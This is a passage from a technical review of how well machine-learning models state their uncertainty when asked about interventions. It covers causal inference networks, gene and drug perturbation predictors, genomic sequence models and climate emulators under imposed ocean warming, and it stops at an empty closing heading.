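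Data challenges allow a better check, because the organizers simulate everyone's outcomes both with and without treatment. In the 2016 data, the average effect was typically 0.68 standard deviations of the outcome, and effects for different kinds of people typically had a standard deviation of 0.73. If those effects were normally distributed, the treatment would harm about 18% of people. For individual effects, the organizers scored only the accuracy of the estimates, and only for the few programs that produced them. ACIC, the conference that hosts these competitions, asked for intervals at several levels, from individuals to the whole population, in its 2026 challenge, which has 9,000 data sets.

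### Networks trained on simulated causes

Some recent models learn from simulated answer keys. A *prior-data fitted network* is a neural network that trains on a huge number of artificial data sets and then analyzes a real one in a single pass, without further training. *Do-PFN* (2025) applies the idea to interventions, as does CausalPFN, from the same year. In outline, training a network like Do-PFN works as follows:

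1. Generate a random causal system, with its own variables, arrows and noise.
2. Simulate observational data from it.
3. Set the treatment in the same system and simulate the outcome.
4. Show the network the observational data, ask it for a probability distribution over the outcome of the intervention, and penalize it according to how little probability it gave to what happened.
5. Repeat with millions of systems.

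The middle 90% of the predicted distribution is the 90% interval. The network minimizes its penalty by averaging over all the simulated systems that fit the data, each weighted by how often the simulator produces it. This is Bayesian averaging over causal models, with the simulator as the prior. A well-trained network is therefore calibrated on average across systems from its simulator.

That average can hide much lower coverage in some systems. Suppose that 95% of the simulated systems that fit the data on the nutrient cells have a real effect of the gene on growth, while 5% have only the hidden cause. The ideal network then gives the same 90% interval as the analyst who started out 95% sure of a real effect. This interval covers 92% of outcomes in the systems with a real effect and 55% in the others, which averages out to 90%. If the simulator never produces hidden causes, nothing in training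 makes the network's intervals account for them.

Some of these networks give more than a single estimate of an effect. Do-PFN predicts whole distributions, and *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) notes that some networks produce intervals for the average effect as a by-product. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) is therefore too broad in its objection that existing networks give only a single estimate. Its other objection, that they can't tell a user when an effect is unidentifiable, is harder to answer, because an interval that comes from the simulator's assumptions cannot show whether those assumptions hold.

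*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* tests the networks in different causal settings. In one, the records contain every common cause of treatment and outcome. In another, known as the front-door setting, a common cause is hidden, but the records include an intermediate variable through which the treatment acts, and a known formula recovers the effect. The table shows average errors, where lower is better:

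| Method | All common causes recorded | Front-door setting |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| CausalFM | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Do-PFN | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary predictive network plus the standard formula for the setting | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The errors of CausalPFN and CausalFM, a successor meant to extend the approach to front-door problems, more than doubled when the common cause was hidden. Do-PFN did about equally well in both settings but was the least accurate of the three networks when the common cause was observed. In each setting, a user who knew the causal structure and applied the matching formula did better than all three pretrained networks.

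These figures measure error, not coverage, and an inaccurate network could still be calibrated if its intervals widened enough. To check, researchers would have to measure coverage on systems that the network's own simulator did not generate. The public code for the 2016 challenge would supply 7,700 such systems, though none with a hidden confounder.

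## Are confidence scores for gene and drug perturbations calibrated?

Cell biologists can test interventions more directly than doctors can, because they can silence thousands of genes in nearly identical cells and compare the results with untreated ones. They can therefore easily check predictions about genes that nobody has silenced yet. But Cheng and colleagues note that models for this task rarely provide robust uncertainty estimates, and the studies that do report uncertainty don't all define "calibrated" the same way.

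### How a pooled screen works

A *pooled screen* tests many genes in one dish. The experimenter makes guide molecules, each aimed at one gene. Viruses carry the guides into the cells at a dose low enough that most infected cells receive only one. Some days later, a machine isolates the cells in droplets and labels each cell's RNA with its own barcode. Sequencing then shows which guide each cell received and how many RNA copies of each of several thousand genes it contained.

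Sequencing destroys the cell, so the experimenter can't compare the same cell before and after the perturbation. The measured effect is instead the average difference in expression between cells with a given guide and *control cells*, whose guides target nothing. Biologists usually state it on a logarithmic scale, where −1 means half the normal expression and +1 means double.

A *perturbation model* predicts these differences for every measured gene. Its inputs are typically gene expression in control cells and a description of the intervention, such as the known functions of the silenced gene or the chemical structure of a drug.

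### Four kinds of unfamiliar perturbation

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines, on genes, gene pairs, drugs and cell types held out of training. Most tests used both a random split and a stricter one, with test cases chosen to be far from the training data. Both splits had the same number of cases.

| Test | What the training data lack | Result |
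|---|---|---|
| Unseen gene | All cells in which that gene was perturbed | Overlap of the top 50 genes was 23% lower under the strict split, and correlation 7% lower |
| Unseen pair | The pair, and sometimes one or both of its genes | Wrong direction for 23% of the strongest responses if both genes were familiar, 29% if one was, 36% if neither was |
| Unseen chemistry | The drug and all others with the same core structure, or *scaffold* | Two models got about 81% of directions right but predicted effects less than 30% as large as the real ones |
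| Unseen cell type | All cells of that line | Overlap was 21% lower under the strict split, and correlation 3% lower |

"Overlap" is the share of the 50 genes predicted to change most that were among the 50 that actually changed most. "Correlation" compares predicted and measured changes across all genes. The percentages for unseen genes and cell types are relative changes, averaged over the nine models.

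Correlation barely changed on the harder tests. In one test on cells from unfamiliar donors, all nine models had correlations above 0.9, but their overlap scores were only about 0.35. The models predicted the general response well but missed many of the genes that responded most.

The drug result also affects how wide error bars need to be. If a model predicts a change of 0.3 and the true change is 1, the predicted direction is correct, but the interval still has to extend at least 0.7 above the prediction to contain the true change.

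### Scores that a simple average can match

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines. Five of the seven were *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on data from many cells. None of the seven beat the baselines, according to Bisht and Agarwal's summary in *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026). For unseen perturbations, the deep models did no better than always predicting the average response to the training perturbations.

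That average can score well because many perturbations cause similar changes, such as a general stress response. Suppose each response is the sum of a shared part and an independent part specific to the silenced gene, and the shared part has four times the variance across the measured genes. A model that always predicts the shared part then has a correlation of √(4/5), or about 0.89, with every response, even though its predictions give no information about which gene to silence.

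Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, therefore subtract the training average's score from each model's score. The score is how often a model correctly predicts the direction of change in the genes that responded most. In RPE1 cells, a human retinal line, their best-established gain was 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18). In K562 leukaemia cells the models did no better than the average, and in a smaller screen the interval included zero. Larger models might do better than the fairly simple ones tested, but these results show how little of a high score can be specific to the intervention.

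Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, found the same pattern when predicting which genes would respond to silencing in K562 cells. A gene's expression variance predicted its response better than any score linking it to the silenced gene. Variance ranked a responding gene above a non-responding one 88% of the time, compared with about 70% for the link scores. Adding the link scores to simple gene statistics like variance did not improve the predictions.

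The same problem affects calibration. A laboratory could predict the average past response for every new gene and set the interval's width from the spread of past responses. If the new genes resembled draws from the same list as the past ones, these intervals would be calibrated, but they would be identical for every gene. Calibrated intervals are useful only if they are narrower than these average-based ones, or if their widths show which predictions to trust.

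### Ranking errors and stating their size

Like the deep ensemble in the engineering benchmark, a perturbation model can rank its errors well and still give intervals that are too narrow. Suppose its errors for four silenced genes have standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. If it predicts standard deviations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, it ranks the genes correctly, but its 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be and cover only 59% of outcomes. Doubling every predicted standard deviation would correct the intervals. If it instead predicts 2.8 for every gene, its intervals cover 90% of outcomes on average, but a biologist can't use them to choose which gene to test again.

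The best-known attempts to attach confidence to perturbation predictions mostly concern ranking.

### What PRESCRIBE means by "well calibrated"

PRESCRIBE, the evidential network that Cheng and colleagues designed for unseen gene perturbations, gives each prediction a single confidence score. The score is modeled on the *E-distance*, which measures how different two groups of cells are. The E-distance is twice the average distance between cells from different groups, minus the sum of the average distances within each group. If cells from different groups are 10 units apart on average, and the averages within the groups are 8 and 7, the E-distance is 2 × 10 − (8 + 7) = 5.

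Nobody can calculate this for a gene that nobody has perturbed, so PRESCRIBE uses a substitute, the *pseudo E-distance*:

confidence = 2 × evidence − entropy

*Evidence* is high if the training data contain many perturbations similar to the new one. *Entropy* measures how much the predicted cells vary. Cheng and colleagues rescale both to lie between 10 and 20. Rescaled evidence is 10 + 10ν/(ν + 0.5), where ν is proportional to the density of training perturbations around the new gene. A gene in a dense region with ν = 4.5 has an evidence value of 19, while an isolated gene with ν = 0.05 has 10.9. If both genes have an entropy of 14, their confidence scores are 24 and 7.8.

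Cheng and colleagues prove that this score ranks perturbations in the same order as the true E-distance, assuming that evidence is proportional to the distance between the groups and entropy is proportional to the variation within them. Those assumptions are most of what needed to be proved. On three data sets, the rank correlation between the score and the measured E-distance was 0.36, 0.12 and 0.25.

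The measured E-distance compares perturbed cells with control cells, so it is larger for perturbations with stronger effects. PRESCRIBE is trained to rank those perturbations higher. The study measures accuracy by the correlation between predicted and true changes, which also favors strong effects because the measured change from a weak effect is mostly noise. The score may therefore partly reflect how strong a perturbation's effect is. Cheng and colleagues say the evidence term can distinguish a familiar gene with little effect from an unfamiliar one.

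The score also assumes that similar genes have similar effects. Huang and colleagues make this condition explicit with a bound for a model that copies the response of the nearest training gene:

expected squared error ≤ L²δ² + v

Here δ is the distance to that gene in the model's description of genes, v is the measurement noise, and L is the fastest rate at which responses can change with distance. PRESCRIBE's kind of evidence reflects how close the training genes are, but if L is large, even a close gene may respond very differently. Nobody can measure L for genes without measured responses.

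Cheng and colleagues call confidence scores "well calibrated" if they rise steadily with accuracy. PRESCRIBE's scores ranked its predictions by accuracy better than the alternatives did on all three data sets. Its confidence also fell clearly when a test pair contained one or two unfamiliar genes, while other models' confidence fell only slightly or rose.

The size of the score is much less reliable. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual performance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The table compares PRESCRIBE with GEARS, an earlier network that uses known relationships between genes:

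| Model | Gene pairs, K562 | Single genes, RPE1 | Single genes, K562 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRESCRIBE | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| GEARS with predicted variance | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of five GEARS models | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

PRESCRIBE has the lowest error in every column, but gaps of 0.31 to 0.50 are too large to treat its confidence scores as accurate. "Performance" here is a correlation, so even an error of zero would not give a biologist an interval for the expression of any particular gene.

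### What discarding doubtful predictions gained

Cheng and colleagues discarded the 5% or 10% of PRESCRIBE's predictions with the lowest confidence and report accuracy improvements of over 3% compared with similar models. Because the comparison is with other models, it doesn't directly measure how much the filtering improved accuracy. The test set of gene pairs contained only 32, so discarding 5% removes one or two.

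As a control, they discarded predictions at random, which should leave average accuracy unchanged apart from noise. Accuracy fell from 58.4% to 53.4% when they removed 5% of predictions, but was 58.3% when they removed 10%. If accuracy is the average correlation over the remaining perturbations, a drop to 53.4% is impossible, because removing even the best 5%, each with a perfect correlation, would leave an average of 56.2%. Something else must have differed between those runs, so the control is weak evidence that confidence, rather than chance, produced the gain.

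### Drugs with unfamiliar chemistry

Bisht and Agarwal tested interval width more directly. They used measurements of THP-1 cells, a human leukaemia line that resembles immune cells, taken 24 hours after treatment with one of 14,026 compounds. An ensemble of networks predicted each gene's expression and the standard deviation of the prediction error. No compound in the test set shared a scaffold with any in the training set.

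Over 42 million compound–gene pairs, the predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.33 with the size of the error. Even perfect uncertainty estimates would not reach 1, because an individual error can be small when its standard deviation is large. The predicted standard deviation averaged 0.12 in the most confident tenth of cases and 0.51 in the least confident tenth. If the predicted standard deviations were spread evenly over that range and exactly right, with normal errors, the correlation would be about 0.44.

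The intervals were somewhat too narrow:

| Interval | Target coverage | Measured coverage | After multiplying widths by 1.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 standard deviation | 68% | 60% | 68% |
| ± 2 standard deviations | 95% | 89% | 94% |

Bisht and Agarwal fitted the factor of 1.17 on two thirds of the folds, and the correction worked on the scaffolds in the remaining third. The factor was nearly the same whichever fold they left out. This is a good result for held-out chemistry, although the study began at a hackathon and covers one cell line at one dose.

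But a single factor can't correct every level of confidence. If errors are normally distributed, the average absolute error should be about 0.8 times the standard deviation, which is 0.10 for the most confident tenth of predictions and 0.41 for the least confident tenth. The measured averages were 0.15 and 0.43. After widening by 17%, the most confident predictions would still have errors about a third larger than stated, while the least confident would have errors slightly smaller than stated. A biologist who selects the most confident predictions would mostly get intervals that are too narrow.

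The pooled correlation also mixes differences between genes with differences between drugs. Some genes are noisy whatever the drug. A model that learned only which genes are noisy could give every drug the same set of error bars and still have a clear correlation over millions of pairs. Bisht and Agarwal suggest using the predicted standard deviation to decide which new compounds have trustworthy predictions. Testing whether this works would require comparing the predictions for different drugs on the same gene.

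The measured 89% is also marginal coverage, an average over all pairs, so coverage could be much lower for the few genes that respond to a drug. For example, coverage would be 89% if 95% of pairs involved genes that barely change, and the intervals covered 92% of those pairs but only 32% of the rest. The conformal test on K562 cells described earlier didn't resolve this either, because it left out the strongest responders.

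Bisht and Agarwal's main finding is that the ranking of models can depend heavily on which genes count most in the accuracy score. A linear model came first of six when they gave each gene one fixed weight, based on how little its expression varied. When they gave more weight to the genes that each compound changed, the same model came fifth and the deep networks came first. They didn't report coverage with the second set of weights.

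On that second measure, the best model's squared error was 0.498, compared with 0.539 for predicting the average response. Its typical error was therefore only about 4% smaller. If both methods used calibrated intervals of constant width, knowing a drug's chemistry would narrow the intervals by roughly 4%.

### A calibrator from the wrong cells

The factor of 1.17 worked because the training and test compounds acted on the same cells in the same kind of experiment. Kendiukhov tested whether a correction still works in a different type of cell. He examined six methods that score how likely it is that one gene controls another, a relationship called a *regulatory link*, and checked their scores against results from gene-silencing screens.

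The raw scores were badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.27 to 0.47. This error is the average gap between a method's confidence in a set of links and the share of them that are real. For example, if a method gives a set of links 70% confidence and 30% are real, the gap is 0.40. *Isotonic regression* replaces each score with the share of real links among similar scores, without reversing the order of any two. It reduced the error to between 0.06 and 0.08 but did not make the methods better at telling real links from false ones.

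Kendiukhov then applied calibrators fitted on K562 cells to a data set on T cells, a type of immune cell:

| Scores and calibrator | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.27–0.47 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.06–0.08 |
| K562 calibrator used on T cells | 0.32–0.42 |
| T-cell calibrator used on T cells | 0.002–0.031 |

The transferred calibrators left the T-cell scores about as badly calibrated as the raw scores had been in the original test. The two data sets also came from different studies, so the change in cell type may not be the only cause.

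A difference in how common real links are could be enough to explain the failure. If a calibrator learns from data in which 45% of the tested links are real, the probabilities it assigns to similar scores average about 45%. In a data set where only 5% are real, the calibration error is then at least 0.40, even if the scores still rank the links correctly. If the ranking is still correct, recalibrating with a modest number of measurements from the new data set might remove most of the error, but recalibration can't restore a ranking that has changed.

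The local calibrators' errors are tiny, but a calibrator can have zero error without distinguishing between links, if it assigns every link the local share of real ones. Conformal prediction showed a similar trade-off. For one method, its sets contained the right answer at least 95% of the time, but only 13% of the sets contained just one answer. Most of the others presumably contained both "link" and "no link".

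Kendiukhov concludes that laboratories must refit calibrators for each data set. For a new cell type, that means first silencing some of its genes, which is part of the work the model was meant to save. Control cells might help, since they require no new perturbations. When Mao and colleagues used control cells to adjust for differences between studies, the share of correctly predicted directions rose from 57% to between 61% and 63%. They measured accuracy, so it is still unknown whether the same adjustment would help a calibrator transfer between data sets.

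### When the intervention is a change in the DNA

Another group of models predicts gene activity from the DNA sequence. To predict the effect of a *variant*, a difference in the sequence, the user runs the model on both versions and subtracts one result from the other. Most of these models are trained on a single reference genome, so their training data include differences in activity between places in that genome but not between two versions of the same place. Predicting a variant's effect therefore means inferring the effect of an intervention from observed differences between places.

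*Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models* (Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether copies of the same model agree when trained with different random seeds. The researchers trained five copies of Basenji2, which reads about 131,000 DNA letters at a time. They compared the copies' predictions first on unaltered sequences held back from training, then on variants that statistical analysis of human populations had identified as likely causes of differences in gene expression.

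| Task | All five right | Copies disagree | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize an active gene start in the reference genome | about 60% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Predict whether a variant raises or lowers expression | 29% | 55% | 16% |

The copies disagreed far more often about variants, so the ensemble's uncertainty did rise when the task changed from observation to intervention. They also disagreed more often when the predicted effect was small, which is appropriate.

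Agreement between the copies did not reliably mean they were right, though. Bajwa and colleagues estimate the probability that a variant raises expression as the share of copies that predict an increase. When all five agree, this method gives their predicted direction a probability of 100%, but they were right only about 65% of the time. (Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference data, which come from populations rather than from editing the DNA.) In 10 of 13 tissues, a majority vote was more accurate than a single copy, but only slightly, so most of the errors did not come from random differences between training runs.

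Five copies of a model also give only a coarse estimate of confidence. If each copy guessed at random between two answers, all five would still agree 6.25% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), which compares ensembles, Bayesian networks and dropout, has the same limitation. With five seeds, even a change in uncertainty that goes in the same direction every time can't reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the study reports how many seeds agree.

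Predictions for whole personal genomes have the same problem with direction. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* tested Enformer, a larger model, on differences in brain gene expression between people. Predictions were significantly correlated with measured expression for 598 of 6,825 genes, but for about a third of those (195), the correlation was negative, meaning the predicted direction was backwards. Averaging several versions of the prediction didn't change this result.

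These studies concern direction, so they can't show whether an interval has the right width. *Robust Machine Learning for Regulatory Sequence Modeling* (Yang, 2026) measured interval coverage in a simulation, where the true rules were known. A network learned to predict activity from DNA sequences containing *motifs*, short patterns that transcription factors bind to. Yang then changed the effects of the motifs, as might happen in another cell type, or made the measurements much noisier. The last column of the table shows what the coverage would be if the errors grew but the intervals stayed the same width, assuming normal errors.

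| Condition | Mean squared error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage expected at unchanged width |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.10 | 85% | 85% |
| Motif effects changed | 0.21 | 66% | 69% |
| Noisier measurements | 1.50 | 30% | 29% |

The last two columns nearly match, which suggests that the network hardly widened its intervals. Both changes were mechanism shifts, so they could not be detected from the DNA sequences. A mild covariate shift, a change in the sequences' overall composition, barely affected the error.

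Giving the network a list of known motifs raised coverage to 90% under the training conditions and to 72% when the motif effects changed. Coverage stayed near 30% when the measurements were noisy. Discarding the least certain predictions still lowered the average error in several of Yang's tests, but it helped less when measurement noise caused most of the error.

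## Do climate emulators reveal their own errors when warming is imposed?

Biologists can check a prediction about a gene by silencing it, but nobody can warm the whole ocean by 4 °C to check a prediction about the atmosphere, so climate scientists impose the warming in simulations. They also use this test on emulators, which are machine-learning models that reproduce a physical simulation or a record of the Earth system with little computation. In the tests so far, the spread between an emulator's repeated runs of the same case, which a user might take as its error bar, has been a poor indicator of large errors. Other checks have done better.

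### The uniform-warming experiment

In nature, the ocean and the atmosphere heat and cool each other. In this experiment, the modeller prescribes the sea surface temperature and simulates only the atmosphere, so the air cannot warm or cool the sea. One run uses recorded sea surface temperatures, and another uses the same temperatures plus 2 K or 4 K (2 °C or 4 °C) everywhere. The response is the average of the warmed run minus the average of the unwarmed run.

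Real oceans do not warm evenly, but the test is simple, and physicists understand several of the responses well:

- Land warms more than the sea, because its surface is drier.
- High in the tropical atmosphere, the air warms more than it does near the surface, because rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses.
- Average rainfall increases by about 3% per kelvin.
- The planet loses more energy to space, which limits further warming.

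An emulator trained on recent decades has no training data from an ocean this warm. The laws of physics stay the same, so the experiment is mainly a severe covariate shift.

### The first intercomparison

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first round of the AI Model Intercomparison Project, to which six groups submitted eight emulators. The groups could train them only on the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Each emulator then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, using the recorded sea temperatures and sea ice. The decade from 2015 tested the emulators on years after the training period, although one of them, DLESyM, had trained on the first year and a half of that decade. The groups had to run each emulator five times, by whatever method they chose, and the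 project also requested ensembles with the sea 2 K and 4 K warmer.

The spread among an emulator's five historical runs was generally small compared with its bias, the difference between its long-term average and ERA5's. Most emulators had smaller biases than GFDL-CM4, an established physical model, but unlike GFDL-CM4, they were trained on ERA5.

With a warmer sea, the emulators disagreed with one another much more:

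| Emulator | How its five runs differed | Response to the warmer sea |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Not stated | Extra warming over land, close to the physical model |
| DLESyM | Starting date | Extra warming over land, close to the physical model |
| ArchesWeather | Starting date | General warming, with nothing extra over land |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Random noise | General warming, with nothing extra over land |
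| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Starting date | Too little warming over the ocean, implausible cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Saved versions of the network, and type of noise | Too little warming over the ocean, implausible cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Not stated | Too little warming over the ocean, implausible cooling over land |

The eighth submission, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD and shares its underlying simulation.

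The three emulators that cooled the land when the ocean was warmed were also the three that Henn and colleagues single out for missing much of the extra warming in the held-out decade, 2015–2024. If the two failures were unrelated, and exactly three of the six groups had each kind, the same three would have both by chance one time in 20. This is weak evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were known, but it suggests checking an emulator on the warmest recent years before trusting its predictions for a warmer ocean.

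### Why five runs can share one error

Weather is chaotic, so two runs that start a day apart soon have storms in different places, but most of these differences cancel in a 46-year average. If the yearly temperature of a land region varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.5 K, the 46-year average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√46, or about 0.07 K. The difference between a warmed run and an ordinary run then has a standard deviation of about 0.1 K. If the correct response is a warming of 5 K and the emulator has learned a response of −1 K, its five runs will give about −1.0 K with a spread of about 0.1 K, so the 6 K error will be about 60 times the spread.

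All five runs use the same trained weights, so they sample the weather that one network produces. Drawing new random noise in a generative emulator also samples the weather from one network. To sample uncertainty about the network itself, a group would have to retrain it, change its design or train it on different data. Even then, the new networks could share the same error, as the ensemble members in earlier sections did.

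Of the eight submissions, cBottle came closest to varying the network itself, because its runs used different versions saved during training. Its runs also differed from one another more than those of most other submissions. But four of its five runs used noise whose correlation halved every 24 hours, while the fifth used noise that was independent from one moment to the next. The developers chose the 24-hour setting, and a longer one would have made monthly averages vary more. The width of an error bar based on this spread therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to how well the emulator predicts warming.

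Henn and colleagues do not report the spread of the warmed runs or test whether retrained copies would disagree about land. The claim that runs from different starts would agree on the wrong answer is therefore an inference from how the runs were made. A smaller study supports this inference.

### Right about rain, wrong about land and energy

*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming* (Zhang, 2025) reports ten-year runs of three emulators and AM4, a physical model, each with and without a 2 K increase in sea surface temperature. The emulators were earlier versions of models in the intercomparison.

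| Response to +2 K | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tropical rainfall, per kelvin | +4.6% | +3.8% | +3.1% | +4.5% |
| Land | Warms more than the sea | Warms more than the sea | Warms in some places, cools in others | Extra warming weak or absent |
| High tropical air | Warms more than the surface | Warms more than the surface | Warms about as much as the surface | Warms about as much as the surface |
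| Net energy flow at the top of the atmosphere | Clear loss | No output | Weaker loss | Gain |

Average rainfall rose by about as much in all three emulators as in AM4. Zhang suggests that the emulators could learn this response from present-day weather, because warmer air already holds more water vapour and moister air produces more rain. But the match was partly luck, because two errors partly cancelled. Heavy tropical rain begins once the air contains enough vapour, and this threshold rises with warming. In the emulators the threshold tended to rise too little, which produces too much rain, while rainfall in the moistest air increased too little. These errors might not cancel at 4 K.

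The energy gain in cBottle is more serious. Let ΔT be the imposed warming and ΔN the resulting change in energy absorbed minus energy lost. The *feedback parameter* is

λ = ΔN/ΔT

If λ is negative, a warmer planet loses energy and cools back toward its original temperature. In cBottle, λ was positive because the planet reflected much less sunlight as the sea warmed, and the extra energy it absorbed exceeded the extra heat it lost to space. If the ocean had been free to respond, it would have kept warming without limit, because each rise in temperature would have added more energy.

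Zhang repeated the cBottle experiment with two other random seeds and got consistent results. ACE2's overall performance also barely depended on its starting conditions. Someone who treated agreement between such runs as a sign of reliability would have trusted a prediction of runaway climate change.

The energy budget alone showed that the response was unstable, so this physical check revealed the error without a reference model. Zhang also found that the emulators' average circulation had air flowing through the ground at some latitudes, which is impossible. Checks like these can rule out a prediction, but a prediction that passes them may still be wrong.

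When Zhang warmed only patches of ocean, cBottle lost energy, as it should. Warm patches resemble the El Niño events in its training data, while warming everywhere does not. So the same emulator can be reasonable for one intervention on the sea surface and useless for another.

NeuralGCM, which keeps the physical equations for large-scale air flow and learns only the remaining processes, did best on most of these tests. It became unstable in one configuration with 2 K of warming, but instability makes the failure obvious. Its stratosphere, the layer above most weather, cooled notably, while AM4's hardly cooled at all. This error may have a different cause from the others. In observations, the stratosphere cooled while the sea warmed, mainly because rising carbon dioxide causes both. An emulator that is not given the carbon dioxide level could attribute the cooling to the warmer sea, as the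 model of untouched cells attributed growth to the gene instead of the unrecorded nutrient. Zhang did not test this explanation.

The intercomparison deliberately created a similar risk by excluding carbon dioxide from the inputs. Otherwise, an emulator could infer the date from carbon dioxide's steady rise and memorize when particular El Niños happened. Henn and colleagues note that emulators could still learn the effects of carbon dioxide through its correlation with sea temperature. Carbon dioxide also warms land directly, so this confounding should make emulators warm land too much in the experiment, and it can't explain why three of them cooled it.

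### Did every emulator receive the same warming?

Sea temperature does not exist over land, but most networks need a number in every grid cell. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 filled land with a constant and left it unchanged when the sea warmed. DLESyM interpolated the sea temperature across the continents, so its land values warmed too. ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM merged the sea temperatures with other values for land.

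"Plus 4 K" therefore meant a different intervention for different emulators. In cBottle, for example, the sea warmed while the land value stayed fixed at 290 K, which created a new contrast at every coast. An anonymous referee, in *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”* (2026), recommended major revisions, partly because the paper does not separate the effect of these choices from a real failure to extrapolate. The referee also asked the authors to show ensemble spread more often. A second referee, on the journal's discussion page for *AIMIP Phase 1*, called the manuscript ready to publish.

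The filling method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ArchesWeather filled with a constant and predicted warming over land, while ACE2.1 filled with merged values and predicted cooling there. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as a network's sensitivity to changes over large areas, must also matter.

### Training on several climates

One remedy is to train on simulations of other climates, since the historical record covers only one. Clark and colleagues did this with ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 coupled to a simple ocean and trained on physical simulations with several levels of carbon dioxide. According to Zhang, it produces the extra land warming that ACE2 lacks when trained on ERA5 alone. Its stratosphere also cools when carbon dioxide rises. So the architecture can produce the right response, but ACE2 did not learn it from the historical record.

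Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, trained an emulator called ArchesClimate-SSP on a French climate model's simulations of the past and of five future emissions scenarios. Its inputs are the concentrations of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and ozone, and the amounts of several aerosols (fine particles in the air). It predicts the ocean's temperature itself, so it does not need prescribed sea surface temperatures as an input.

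The main test of Clyne and colleagues' emulator was a scenario they had not used to build it, in which carbon dioxide peaks around mid-century and then falls. The emulator's typical error for land temperatures in the 2090s was 0.97 K, compared with 1.10 K for MESMER-M, an established statistical emulator that was given the correct global temperature each year. In a scenario with very high emissions, their emulator followed the global trend even after 2081, when carbon dioxide exceeded anything in training, though it was less accurate in the Arctic. Its ensemble spread was close to its error on one scenario that they had used to choose its settings.

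That match covers only part of the uncertainty, because all the runs came from one trained network. When Clyne and colleagues trained the network three times with different random seeds, the error ranged from 1.04 K to 1.26 K. The spread also depends on how much noise the user injects. Reducing the noise to 40% of its usual level cut the spread from 2.6 K to 1.0 K, but the error fell only from 2.5 K to 2.0 K.

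Two interventions revealed errors that had not appeared in the scenarios. In the first, carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled. The physical model warmed quickly and then slowly for decades, because the ocean takes time to absorb heat. ArchesClimate-SSP came within 1 K of its final temperature in the first five years and then levelled off. A version trained to make a single prediction instead of an ensemble reproduced the slow warming much better but underestimated the total. Clyne and colleagues suspect that the training objective for the ensemble caused the jump. ACE2-SOM also changed too quickly when Clark and colleagues quadrupled carbon dioxide, so there may be a more general cause. In gradual scenarios, carbon dioxide and temperature rise together, so an emulator can do well without learning the delay between them.

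For the second intervention, they held one gas at its pre-industrial level and let everything else follow the overshoot scenario:

| Gas held at its pre-industrial level | Cooling by about 2100 in the emulator | Expected cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2.0 K | 1.5 K |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.0 K | 0.2 K |

The expected values come from standard formulas for each gas's warming effect. Nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide rise together in the training scenarios, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of the warming each gas causes. The same problem arises with two genes that always have equal expression in untouched cells. The emulator can predict a scenario in which both gases follow their usual course, but it overstates the benefit of cutting nitrous oxide alone by a factor of ten. A version trained on a Canadian climate model made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that the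 error comes more from the scenarios and the training method than from one physical model. Simulations that change only nitrous oxide would provide the missing information, which more runs of the same scenarios would lack.

### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested an ocean emulator on a past climate. They trained it on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate, then gave it the winds, surface heating and sunlight from the same physical model's simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth had different seasons because its orbit was different.

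The mid-Holocene test mostly presents familiar values in a new arrangement, which makes it gentler than a test on warming. In any region, at most 0.01% of its temperatures and salinities lay outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with rising carbon dioxide.

The emulator's pattern of change in the seasonal cycle of the upper Pacific closely matched the physical model's, with a correlation of 0.87. Two simpler models that predicted the ocean directly from the surface inputs, without using its previous state, reached only 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator had learned something about how the ocean evolves. But its response was too small, with a standard deviation across the region that was only 66% of the correct value. When each emulator was run in the climate it was trained on, the difference between the two climates was almost exactly the right size.

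The ensemble spread did not reveal this error. Five runs from different starting states, all driven by the same repeated average year of surface conditions, had a spread of at most 0.000006 °C in their average response. The physical model's response varied by up to 0.045 °C between 25-year periods, thousands of times more. Subel and Zanna therefore measured uncertainty using the variation between saved versions of the network instead of ensemble spread.

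Across those versions, further training could also worsen the response to the new climate, even after the usual measures of error in the training climate had levelled off. A group that chose its final network by its fit to the training climate could easily have chosen a worse one for the mid-Holocene.

### Testing on another season

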